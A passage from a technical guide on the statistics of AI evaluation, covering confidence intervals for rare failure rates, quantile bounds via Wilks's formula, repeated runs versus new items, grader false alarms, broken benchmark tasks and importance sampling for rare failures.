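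Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two do. A system with a true rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of that limit, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 runs, which is enough to fail the shortest test. The evaluator has to choose one of these test lengths beforehand, because extending a test only after a failure gives a system that exceeds the limit extra chances to pass.

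### When a few runs fail

The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, applies the same reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5 percent chance of seeing that number or more. The table compares it with the usual interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, for a test of 1,000 runs.

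| Failures in 1,000 runs | Exact 95% interval | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37% | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 0.38% to 1.62% |

With no failures in 1,000 samples, the exact two-sided 95 percent interval has an upper limit of 0.37 percent, compared with 0.3 percent under the rule of three. The two-sided limit is higher because it allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at the upper end, while the rule of three allows the full 5 percent.

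The usual confidence interval is based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this interval for any test with many questions and scores of finite variance. Miller thinks simple cases don't need bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results.

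Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that many current tests are too small for the usual 95 percent confidence interval to be reliable. Some have only tens of questions because experts have to write them. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100 percent. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

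The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both did well at every sample size. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, always stays between 0 and 1. The Bayesian interval assumes that all accuracies are equally likely before any runs. After *S* successes in *N* runs, it is the middle 95 percent of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. The simulation gives the Bayesian interval an advantage, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, however, it still generally did no worse than the usual interval.

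The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both accept the central limit theorem for large tests. But even a very large test may not be enough for rare failures, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of failures rather than the number of runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator does 10,000 runs, 37 percent of such tests will have no failures, and the usual interval will shrink to a single point at zero. Across all such tests, the interval contains the true rate only 63 percent of the time.

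Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which they consider too wide. That advice suits ordinary accuracies better than rare failures. When a test has so few samples that it would produce only 0.17 failures on average, the 95 percent Wilson interval misses the true rate about 16 percent of the time. In these cases its lower limit is too high, so it overstates the failure rate, which is the more cautious error. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time whatever that rate is, which justifies some extra width in a safety claim.

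The Bayesian method gives almost the same answer as the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, it gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 0.99 percent. But this calculation assumes that, before any runs, the failure rate is equally likely to be above or below 50 percent. An evaluator who starts with more confidence in the system will get a smaller upper bound from the same runs, and should say how much that assumption lowered the bound.

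### What precision and comparisons cost

Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than ruling it out. If the true rate is *p*, the standard error of the rate observed over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is small, this is about 1/√(*np*) as a fraction of *p*, where *np* is the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10 percent of the rate therefore requires about 100 failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this takes about 10 million runs for a rate of 1 in 100,000. A 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percent of the rate would take about 38 million.

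Comparing two systems requires a power calculation. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, *δ*, and how often the test should detect it. With the usual 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power, the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K*_A + *σ*²_B/*K*_B) / *δ*²

where *n* is the number of items, *ω*² is the variance across items of the difference between the systems' long-run scores, *σ*² is each system's average variance between runs of one item, and *K* is its number of runs per item. With one run per item and no tendency for the systems to fail on the same items, the middle bracket is *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B). Telling a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent then takes about 23,500 runs per system, in which the evaluator can expect about 24 failures from one system and 47 from the other.

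| Failure rate | Runs without failure that rule it out | Runs per system to distinguish it from double the rate | Runs to measure it with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 200 | 900 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,300 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 2.4 million | 10 million |

Models with different failure rates can look equally good on a test with too few samples to measure rare failures. On variations of one grade-school mathematics problem, Kim and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 0.025 percent for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and 0.061 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Each answer was a majority vote among 16 outputs. A test with 1,000 answers would show no failures about 78 percent of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 54 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By the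 formula above, an evaluator who chose variations at random would need about 53,000 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably. Methods that concentrate on failure-prone prompts need far fewer answers.

Giving both systems the same items reduces *ω*² if items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In one example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* assumes evenly spread item scores, a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems and no variation between runs. It uses an *ω*² of 1/9 to calculate that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 items. These assumptions give an *ω*² of 1/12, so 727 items would be enough.

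### Intervals for a quantile

To estimate a quantile, an evaluator sorts the results and takes the one at the right position. The sorted results also show how uncertain the estimate is. Each result has probability *q* of falling below the true *q* quantile, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The probability that the true quantile lies between the *i*th and *j*th lowest results is

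Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

where the sum runs from *k* = *i* to *j* − 1. *Confidence and Assurance of Percentiles* (2024) uses this approach for independent samples from one population. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

With 100 items, a 95 percent interval for the 5th percentile runs from the 2nd lowest score to the 11th lowest. If those scores are 0.2 and 0.6, the evaluator knows little about the tail. With 1,000 items, the interval runs roughly from the 37th lowest to the 64th lowest, and those two scores are usually much closer together. The tail mean has no comparable interval unless the scores have a known limit, because one unseen extreme result could change it by any amount.

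### Wilks's formula

Often the evaluator needs only a bound on how bad the tail is. The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to get one from the sorted results, and nuclear engineers use his method to check simulated accidents against safety limits. If high scores are bad, the worst of *n* results is at or above the true *q* quantile with probability 1 − *q*^*n*, because the chance that all *n* fall below it is *q*^*n*. This probability first reaches 95 percent at *n* = 59 for the 95th percentile, since 0.95^59 is 0.048, and at *n* = 299 for the 99th.

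This is the same calculation as the rule of three, with "worse than the true 99th percentile" in place of "failure." Using the second- or third-worst result as the bound requires more results, just as ruling out a given failure rate requires more runs when a failure has been observed.

| Quantile to bound with 95% confidence | Results needed to use the worst | To use the second worst | To use the third worst |
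|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95th percentile | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

When low scores are bad, the same numbers apply to the lowest results. The lowest of 59 independent scores is at or below the true 5th percentile with 95 percent confidence.

Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticize the 95/95 version of the method because repeating it can easily give a higher bound. In a simulation in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), the bound, which is the maximum of 59 results, was about 45 for the first set and higher for 234 of the next 1,000 sets.

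The formula is still correct, because the bound is only meant to be at or above the 95th percentile. In nine sets out of ten, the worst of 59 results falls between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles. Up to 5 percent of results can exceed even a valid bound, so a system that meets a 95/95 limit can still exceed the limit in rare cases. Repeating the test until a set passes defeats its purpose. If 5 percent of a system's results exceed the limit, one set of 59 has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten sets passes is 39 percent.

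*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) points out that a bound based on the second- or third-worst result varies less but requires a larger sample. Extra results between the sizes in the table are partly wasted. With 92 results, for example, the evaluator must still use the worst one, and the confidence is 99.1 percent when only 95 percent is required. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) attributes the fact that Wilks's bounds are often more extreme than necessary to these jumps between sample sizes.

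### Why repeated runs do not replace new items

Both the rule of three and Wilks's formula require independent results. Suppose a system always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator who runs three random prompts 100 times each will see no failures 97 percent of the time. Those 300 runs count as only three independent samples of prompts, so the exact upper bound on the share of bad prompts is 63 percent. If 300 random prompts were run once each with no failures, the bound would be 1 percent.

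Most cases are less extreme. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of results in each group and *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results they are worth. For repeated runs, each item is a group. In the earlier example of two systems that both average 90 percent, system A always gets the same result on an item, so *ρ* is 1, and ten runs on each of 100 items are worth 100 independent results. System B is equally likely to fail on every item, so *ρ* is 0, and the same runs are worth 1,000.

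Results on different items can also be correlated. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied mathematics problems built from templates, each of which produces many versions with different names and numbers. For a small Qwen model, *ρ* was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Across random draws of 100 problems, the average score had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points with ten templates and 2.7 points with 100 templates. An interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

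Grouping matters less when the groups resemble each other. SWE-bench Verified draws 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and *ρ* was only about 0.04. Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two of the projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of results in the same group. The tripled standard error mentioned earlier came from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. But the correction needs many groups, because it estimates the variation between groups from the test itself. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors were still too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. Qiu tried resampling whole templates, which also requires many groups. With ten templates,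 the resulting intervals contained the true score 85 percent of the time. The same approach never worked when all the programming tasks came from one project.

The evaluator can instead estimate *ρ* from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widen the interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought Qiu's intervals for mean scores close to 95 percent coverage, but coverage for pass@16 fell as low as 76 percent. A correction that works for the mean may therefore fail for a summary that depends on the best or worst of several runs, and the evaluator should check it separately for each such summary.

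### Dividing a budget between items and runs

With *K* runs on each of *n* items, the variance of the mean score is

(Var(*p*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n*

where, as before, Var(*p*) is the variance between items and E[*σ*²] is the average variance between runs of one item. More runs reduce only the second term. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A second run on every item reduces the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

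If a new item costs no more than another run, one run per item is best for the mean. With success rates spread evenly, 1,000 items with one run each give a standard error of 1.6 points, while 100 items with ten runs each give 3.2. When items are expensive to write, repeats become worthwhile. If a new item costs *c* times as much as a run, the most efficient number of runs per item is

*K* = √(*c* × E[*σ*²] / Var(*p*))

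If an item costs as much as 50 runs and success rates are spread evenly, this gives ten runs per item. A small pilot with several runs per item can give rough estimates of both variances.

An evaluator who needs a quantile of per-item success rates cannot use one run per item, because each observed rate would be 0 or 100 percent. A few runs per item can also mislead. If every item has a true success rate of 90 percent, the 5th percentile of the observed rates after five runs per item will be about 60 percent.

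The division also depends on whether the evaluator wants to draw conclusions beyond the items in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the long-run score on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, the score over all similar items. A hospital that will use a system only for the 40 procedures on its list needs benchmark accuracy, which it can estimate as precisely as it likes with enough repeated runs. A company that expects new requests every day needs generalized accuracy, which stays uncertain unless the company also adds items. According to NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

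### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty, and calculates the probability *p* that the system succeeds on the item from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

The statistical model treats the items' difficulties as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's spread from the results. Applied to 22 language models on three benchmarks, it gave accuracy estimates similar to those from averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. It also estimated each item's difficulty, which can help an evaluator find flawed questions or subjects in which the language models do poorly. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, for example, chemistry was particularly hard for them.

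Mixed models produce narrower intervals by making extra assumptions, which matter more for the tail than for the mean. An evaluator who assumes that item difficulties are normally distributed is also assuming how many extremely hard items exist, and a 200-item benchmark contains too few of those items to check this well. Mixed models are therefore a good way to get more precise averages from limited data. A quantile taken from the sorted results has a wider interval but is safer for claims about the hardest items.

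### Which prompts to repeat

Safety tests often run each harmful prompt only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A second model labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the label from one random run differed from the majority label across all 20 runs on about 7.5 percent of prompts. Using three runs reduced this to 4.9 percent, and using ten reduced it to 2.2 percent.

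Part of the disagreement comes from mixing temperatures. A single run disagreed with the majority of five runs on 1.3 percent of prompts at temperature zero and 9.7 percent at temperature 1. The comparison also makes short tests look more reliable than they are, because the runs being checked count toward the majority.

A majority label is unsuitable for measuring rare failures because a prompt still counts as a refusal when the model complies in 3 of 20 runs. If the true compliance rate is 15 percent, someone who sends the prompt 20 times has a 96 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Three runs per prompt, the minimum Larsen recommends, are too few to detect such prompts reliably.

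Repeating every prompt many times takes a lot of compute, much of it used on prompts where the model never fails. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied how to choose which prompts to run more times. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small models, first five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each.

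| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed half or more of the prompts that failed in the longer test. The binomial formula predicts such misses. A prompt with a 2 percent failure probability has a 90 percent chance of producing no failures in five runs, but only a 5 percent chance in 150.

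The researchers then trained a classifier on the five-run results to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, and used it to rank the prompts that had not failed in those runs. The top tenth contained 25.4 percent of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7 percent of Gemma's, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. A simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well. It found 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier.

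This ranking helps an evaluator find failures, but most failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe. The failure rate among the selected prompts is also higher than the overall rate, because the evaluator chose prompts that seemed likely to fail.

Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. The automatic grader agreed with one of the researchers on only 80 percent of 200 responses. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 safe responses, 14 percent of prompts that produced only safe responses would appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. Only 3.8 percent of Gemma's previously clean prompts failed in the longer test, so random false alarms must have been rarer than 1 in 1,000 for Gemma. For Qwen, 16 percent failed, so false alarms could account for a larger number of the failures.

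## Telling real tail failures from noise and scoring errors

When an evaluator sorts items from worst to best, the bottom of the list mixes real weaknesses with bad luck and scoring mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 programming tasks, which the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks they reviewed. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, flawed tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark but more than half of the tasks o3 solved least reliably.

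### Bad luck among the worst items

Suppose 100 tasks each have a true success rate of 0.9, and an evaluator runs each one five times. Each task has an 8.1 percent chance of three or fewer successes, so about eight tasks will have a measured success rate of 60 percent or less, even though all 100 are equally hard.

The simplest remedy is to rerun those eight tasks, say 20 times each, and count a task as weak only if it succeeds in 15 or fewer of the new runs. A task with a true success rate of 0.9 has a 4 percent chance of being counted as weak, while a task with a true rate of 0.6 has a 95 percent chance. The evaluator should leave out the original five runs, because the tasks were selected for their bad results in those runs and including them would bias the estimates downward. For example, a task with a true rate of 0.9 that succeeded in three of the five original runs and 18 of the 20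 new ones would have a combined rate of 84 percent.

Rerunning only the worst tasks misses weak tasks that got lucky in the first runs. A task with a true success rate of 0.6 has a 34 percent chance of succeeding in at least four of its first five runs, in which case it would not be rerun. Rerunning every task with at least one failure lowers the chance of missing it to 8 percent, but about 41 of the 100 tasks in the example then need more runs.

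Real failures often recur and have something in common. In three of the examples Kim and colleagues studied, a single value in a mathematics problem accounted for 81 to 86 percent of a model's failures.

### Shrinking estimates toward the mean

If fresh runs cost too much, the evaluator can adjust the original estimates by shrinkage, which moves each item's observed success rate toward the average of all items:

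adjusted rate = mean + *B* × (observed rate − mean)

*B* = Var(*p*) / (Var(*p*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*)

As before, Var(*p*) is the variance between items, E[*σ*²] is the variance between runs of one item, and *K* is the number of runs per item. If all items have the same true rate, *B* is 0 and every item's estimate is the mean. Otherwise, *B* approaches 1 as *K* grows, so with many runs the estimates stay close to the observed rates.

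To estimate Var(*p*), the evaluator subtracts the variance due to chance from the variance of the observed rates. The variance due to chance is the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*K* − 1), where *p̂* is an item's observed rate. In the example of 100 equal tasks, the observed rates have a variance of about 0.018, all due to chance.

Now suppose that true rates average 90 percent but have a standard deviation of about 12 points. With five runs per task, *B* is 0.5, so an observed rate of 60 percent gives an estimated true rate of 75 percent. With 20 runs, *B* is 0.8 and the estimate is 66 percent.

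Shrinkage improves the estimates on average, but it can hide an exceptional task. If the system can never do a task, it will fail all five runs, yet the formula with *B* = 0.5 will give a success rate of 45 percent. An evaluator who suspects that a task is like this should run it again before relying on the adjusted figure.

The evaluator should not take a quantile of the adjusted rates either. When *B* = 0.5, their standard deviation is only about 71 percent of the true standard deviation between items, which makes the lower tail look better than it is. Using the observed rates has the opposite effect, because their standard deviation is about 141 percent of the true one. Taking the quantile from a distribution fitted to all the items together avoids both errors if the distribution has the right shape.

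### False alarms

Fresh runs and shrinkage help correct for luck but not for grader errors. Suppose a grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of acceptable responses. The table shows what it would flag in 100,000 responses.

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 495 | 33% |
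| 0.1% | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 500 | 98% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. It works well for common failures, but when the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, about five in six flags are false and the measured rate is about six times the true one.

A second grader can remove most of the false alarms. If it catches 90 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of acceptable responses, and its errors are independent of the first grader's, it will confirm 90 of the 100 real failures and only two or three of the 500 false alarms. But two graders may misread the same responses. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 250 remain, compared with 90 confirmed real failures.

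Asking the same grader again helps only with random mistakes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a test where the same grader judged saved responses five times. Its verdicts were repeatable, but one model's low score in that batch did not recur when the model generated new responses. The grading script also recorded a response as safe whenever the call to the grader failed, and nobody counted these errors. Evaluators should record the verdict as missing when a call fails.

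A person can read 600 flagged responses in a few days. For rare incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends using an automatic search to flag possible cases and having people review them. The search should miss as few cases as possible, because people can easily discard the false alarms.

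Evaluators also have to read unflagged responses to find failures the grader missed, and a small sample provides little evidence of how many there are. An evaluator who reads 3,000 unflagged responses and finds no failures can rule out only a rate of missed failures above 0.1 percent, which is as large as the true failure rate in the example.

### Correcting the rate with a labeled sample

The evaluator can also leave individual flags unresolved and correct the overall rate. Let *r* be the share of responses that the grader flags, *s* the share of real failures that it flags, and *a* the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The true failure rate *f* is then

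*f* = (*r* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

In the example, *r* is about 0.6 percent, *a* is 0.5 percent and *s* is 1, which gives 0.1 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which dates from 1978, to language-model graders. They estimate *s* and *a* from responses that people have also labeled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

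[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *f*)² *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *f*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *a*)²

where *n* is the number of graded responses, *m*₀ the number of labeled acceptable responses and *m*₁ the number of labeled failures.

When failures are rare, the second term is the main problem. With 1,000 labeled acceptable responses, the standard error of *a* is 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate the evaluator wants to measure. Reducing that error to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 500,000 labels. Reading the 600 flagged responses takes far less work, so the correction suits common failures better than rare ones.

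The correction also requires a grader that can tell good responses from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checks this with *s* − *a*, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, and as it approaches 0, the correction magnifies every error in the inputs.

Using one labeled sample to correct several models' scores is also risky. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler found that a shared correction on these questions could make the worse model look clearly better.

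Small differences in the grader's error rate between models matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose two models both fail 0.1 percent of the time, but the grader's false alarm rate is 0.5 percent for one and 0.7 percent for the other, perhaps because the second model quotes harmful requests before refusing them. If the evaluator estimates the false alarm rate from the first model's labels and uses it to correct both results, the second model will appear to fail three times as often as the first.

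### How often safety graders change their verdicts

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four inexpensive graders and one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol. Each grader read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then judged the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers ran the identical prompt three times at temperature zero, then reworded the policy and had three people confirm that its meaning had not changed.

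| Grader | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes after equivalent rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | none |

The figures for rewording are averages over three kinds of change. Changing only the structure of the policy's sentences had the largest single effect, 10.4 points on Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front had an effect of 9.1 points on DeepSeek-V3.2. Making the policy more lenient changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the graders did respond to the policy's content.

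Difficult cases explain only part of the instability. For the four inexpensive graders, 18 to 43 percent of changed judgments came after an equivalent rewording of the policy in cases that human labelers considered clear. Weng and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because moving an exception may change which rule stands out.

These percentages are not false alarm rates. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, and a grader may be more consistent on ordinary conversations. But if it changes even 1 percent of its verdicts there, it can't measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one verdict per response.

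Other tests have found similar instability outside safety. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier graders changed 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts when the grading was repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends grading at least five times for any published ranking and reporting the share of items whose verdict ever changed. When reporting a tail, the evaluator should also list which of the worst items had verdicts that changed.

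Different graders tend to change their verdicts on different cases. For every pair of graders that Weng and colleagues compared, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20 percent of the cases where at least one did. This is a reason to choose a different model as the second grader, although it doesn't prove that the two make independent mistakes.

### Wrong answer keys and broken tasks

If 4 percent of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, they make up four-fifths of its lowest-scoring 5 percent but lower the mean by at most four points.

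Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such errors in 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They gave 300 GSM8K problems to several models and inspected every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written problems and corrected the answer to one more. One removed problem mentioned ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in another.

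The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half the apparent failures came from flaws in the benchmark and the other half were real. Many developers had stopped using GSM8K because they assumed the remaining errors were mostly noise, which hid real weaknesses. For example, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and then rounded it up anyway. It did so 20 percent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

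Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Some answer keys required actions that the airline's policy prohibited, and others depended on errors in the database. Removing these tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, which implies an average of 1.6 percent on the removed tasks.

Broken tasks affect some reliability measures more than others. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with those on the 26 they considered sound. Predictability and safety scores improved for nearly all agents on the sound tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

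In a comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University warn that benchmark errors can distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. Predictability, for example, depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its results. If an agent is 95 percent confident and solves the task, its squared error is 0.0025. If a faulty answer key marks that solution wrong, the error becomes 0.9025 and the agent looks badly overconfident. An impossible task has less effect on consistency, because an agent that fails it every time is counted as consistent.

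Evaluators can easily find some broken tasks by submitting the benchmark's reference solution, which should pass, and an empty answer, which should fail. *Veritas* (2026) found that the reference solution failed the tests on 22 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line. Some of these failures may have come from the researchers' setup, but any model they tested in that setup would have failed for the same reason.

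Errors can also make a system look better than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer programming benchmark, are broken. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the problem reviewers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. An evaluator who inspects only failures will miss these tasks, so corrections can only raise the score. Checking a random sample of passes as well reduces this bias.

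### The risk of discarding real failures

Reviewers often disagree about which tasks are broken. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the airline tasks and a team at Amazon flagged 24, but only 20 tasks were on both lists. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 12 that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. An evaluator who removed every task GPT-5 flagged would have discarded those 12, along with any real failures on them.

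Excluding a few tasks has little effect on a mean but can remove most of a tail. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs that benchmark, that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers and expects a negligible effect on the overall score. The worst 5 percent of 500 tasks is 25 tasks, so leaving out 23, as OpenAI did, could remove nearly all of that tail.

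The best safeguard is to write the exclusion rules before seeing the new system's results and apply them to every system in the comparison. A rule might exclude tasks whose reference solution fails or whose answer key contradicts the instructions. If no model can solve a task, that is a good reason to inspect it but not to remove it, because the task may simply be hard.

Reviewers should also decide which tasks to remove without knowing how each removal would affect the score. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. Publishing the results with and without the excluded tasks lets readers see how much the tail depends on the exclusions.

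Ambiguous tasks need more thought than wrong answer keys, since real users also give unclear instructions. If the key accepts only one of two reasonable interpretations, the evaluator can change the grading to accept both, or to accept a clarifying question. That keeps the task in the test, and an agent that guesses and cancels the wrong booking still fails it.

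## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Once a failure rate falls to about 1 in 100,000, direct counting takes hundreds of thousands of runs or more. An evaluator can use fewer runs by testing where failures are more common and then calculating what the rate would be in normal use. The main risk is that some kinds of failure never occur in the test and so are left out of the calculation.

### Importance sampling

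Importance sampling means drawing more samples where failures are common, then reweighting them to recover the true rate. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in normal use and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The estimate from *N* runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ)

The weight of a run is *P*/*Q*. If an input is 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, its weight is 1/50, so 50 failures on it count as one. Statisticians call *Q* the proposal distribution. The estimate is unbiased as long as *Q* gives some probability to every input on which the system can fail.

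Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, and 1 percent of inputs cause 90 percent of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9 percent on the risky inputs and about 1 in 100,000 on the rest. The table compares 20,000 randomly chosen runs with a test that moves half of them to the risky inputs.

| | 20,000 random runs | Half on risky inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 2 | 90 |
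| Standard error, as a share of the true rate | 71% | 33% |
| Typical upper bound with 95% confidence | 3.1 in 10,000 | 3.9 in 10,000 |

In the second test, a failure on a risky input has a weight of 0.02 and a failure on an ordinary input has a weight of 1.98. Ninety risky failures give an estimate of 90 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 0.9 in 10,000. This is 10 percent too low because the ordinary inputs carry a tenth of the risk but show no failures in about nine out of ten runs of the test. When an ordinary input does fail, it adds more to the estimate than all 90 risky failures, raising it to 1.9 in 10,000.

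Seeing 45 times as many failures improves the estimate only as much as 4.6 times as many random runs would. The best split, with about a quarter of the runs on risky inputs, would improve it as much as six times as many random runs.

The upper bound gets worse, because 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000 on those inputs. Importance sampling is better for estimating a rate or comparing two systems than for proving that a rate is low.

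### Learning which inputs are risky

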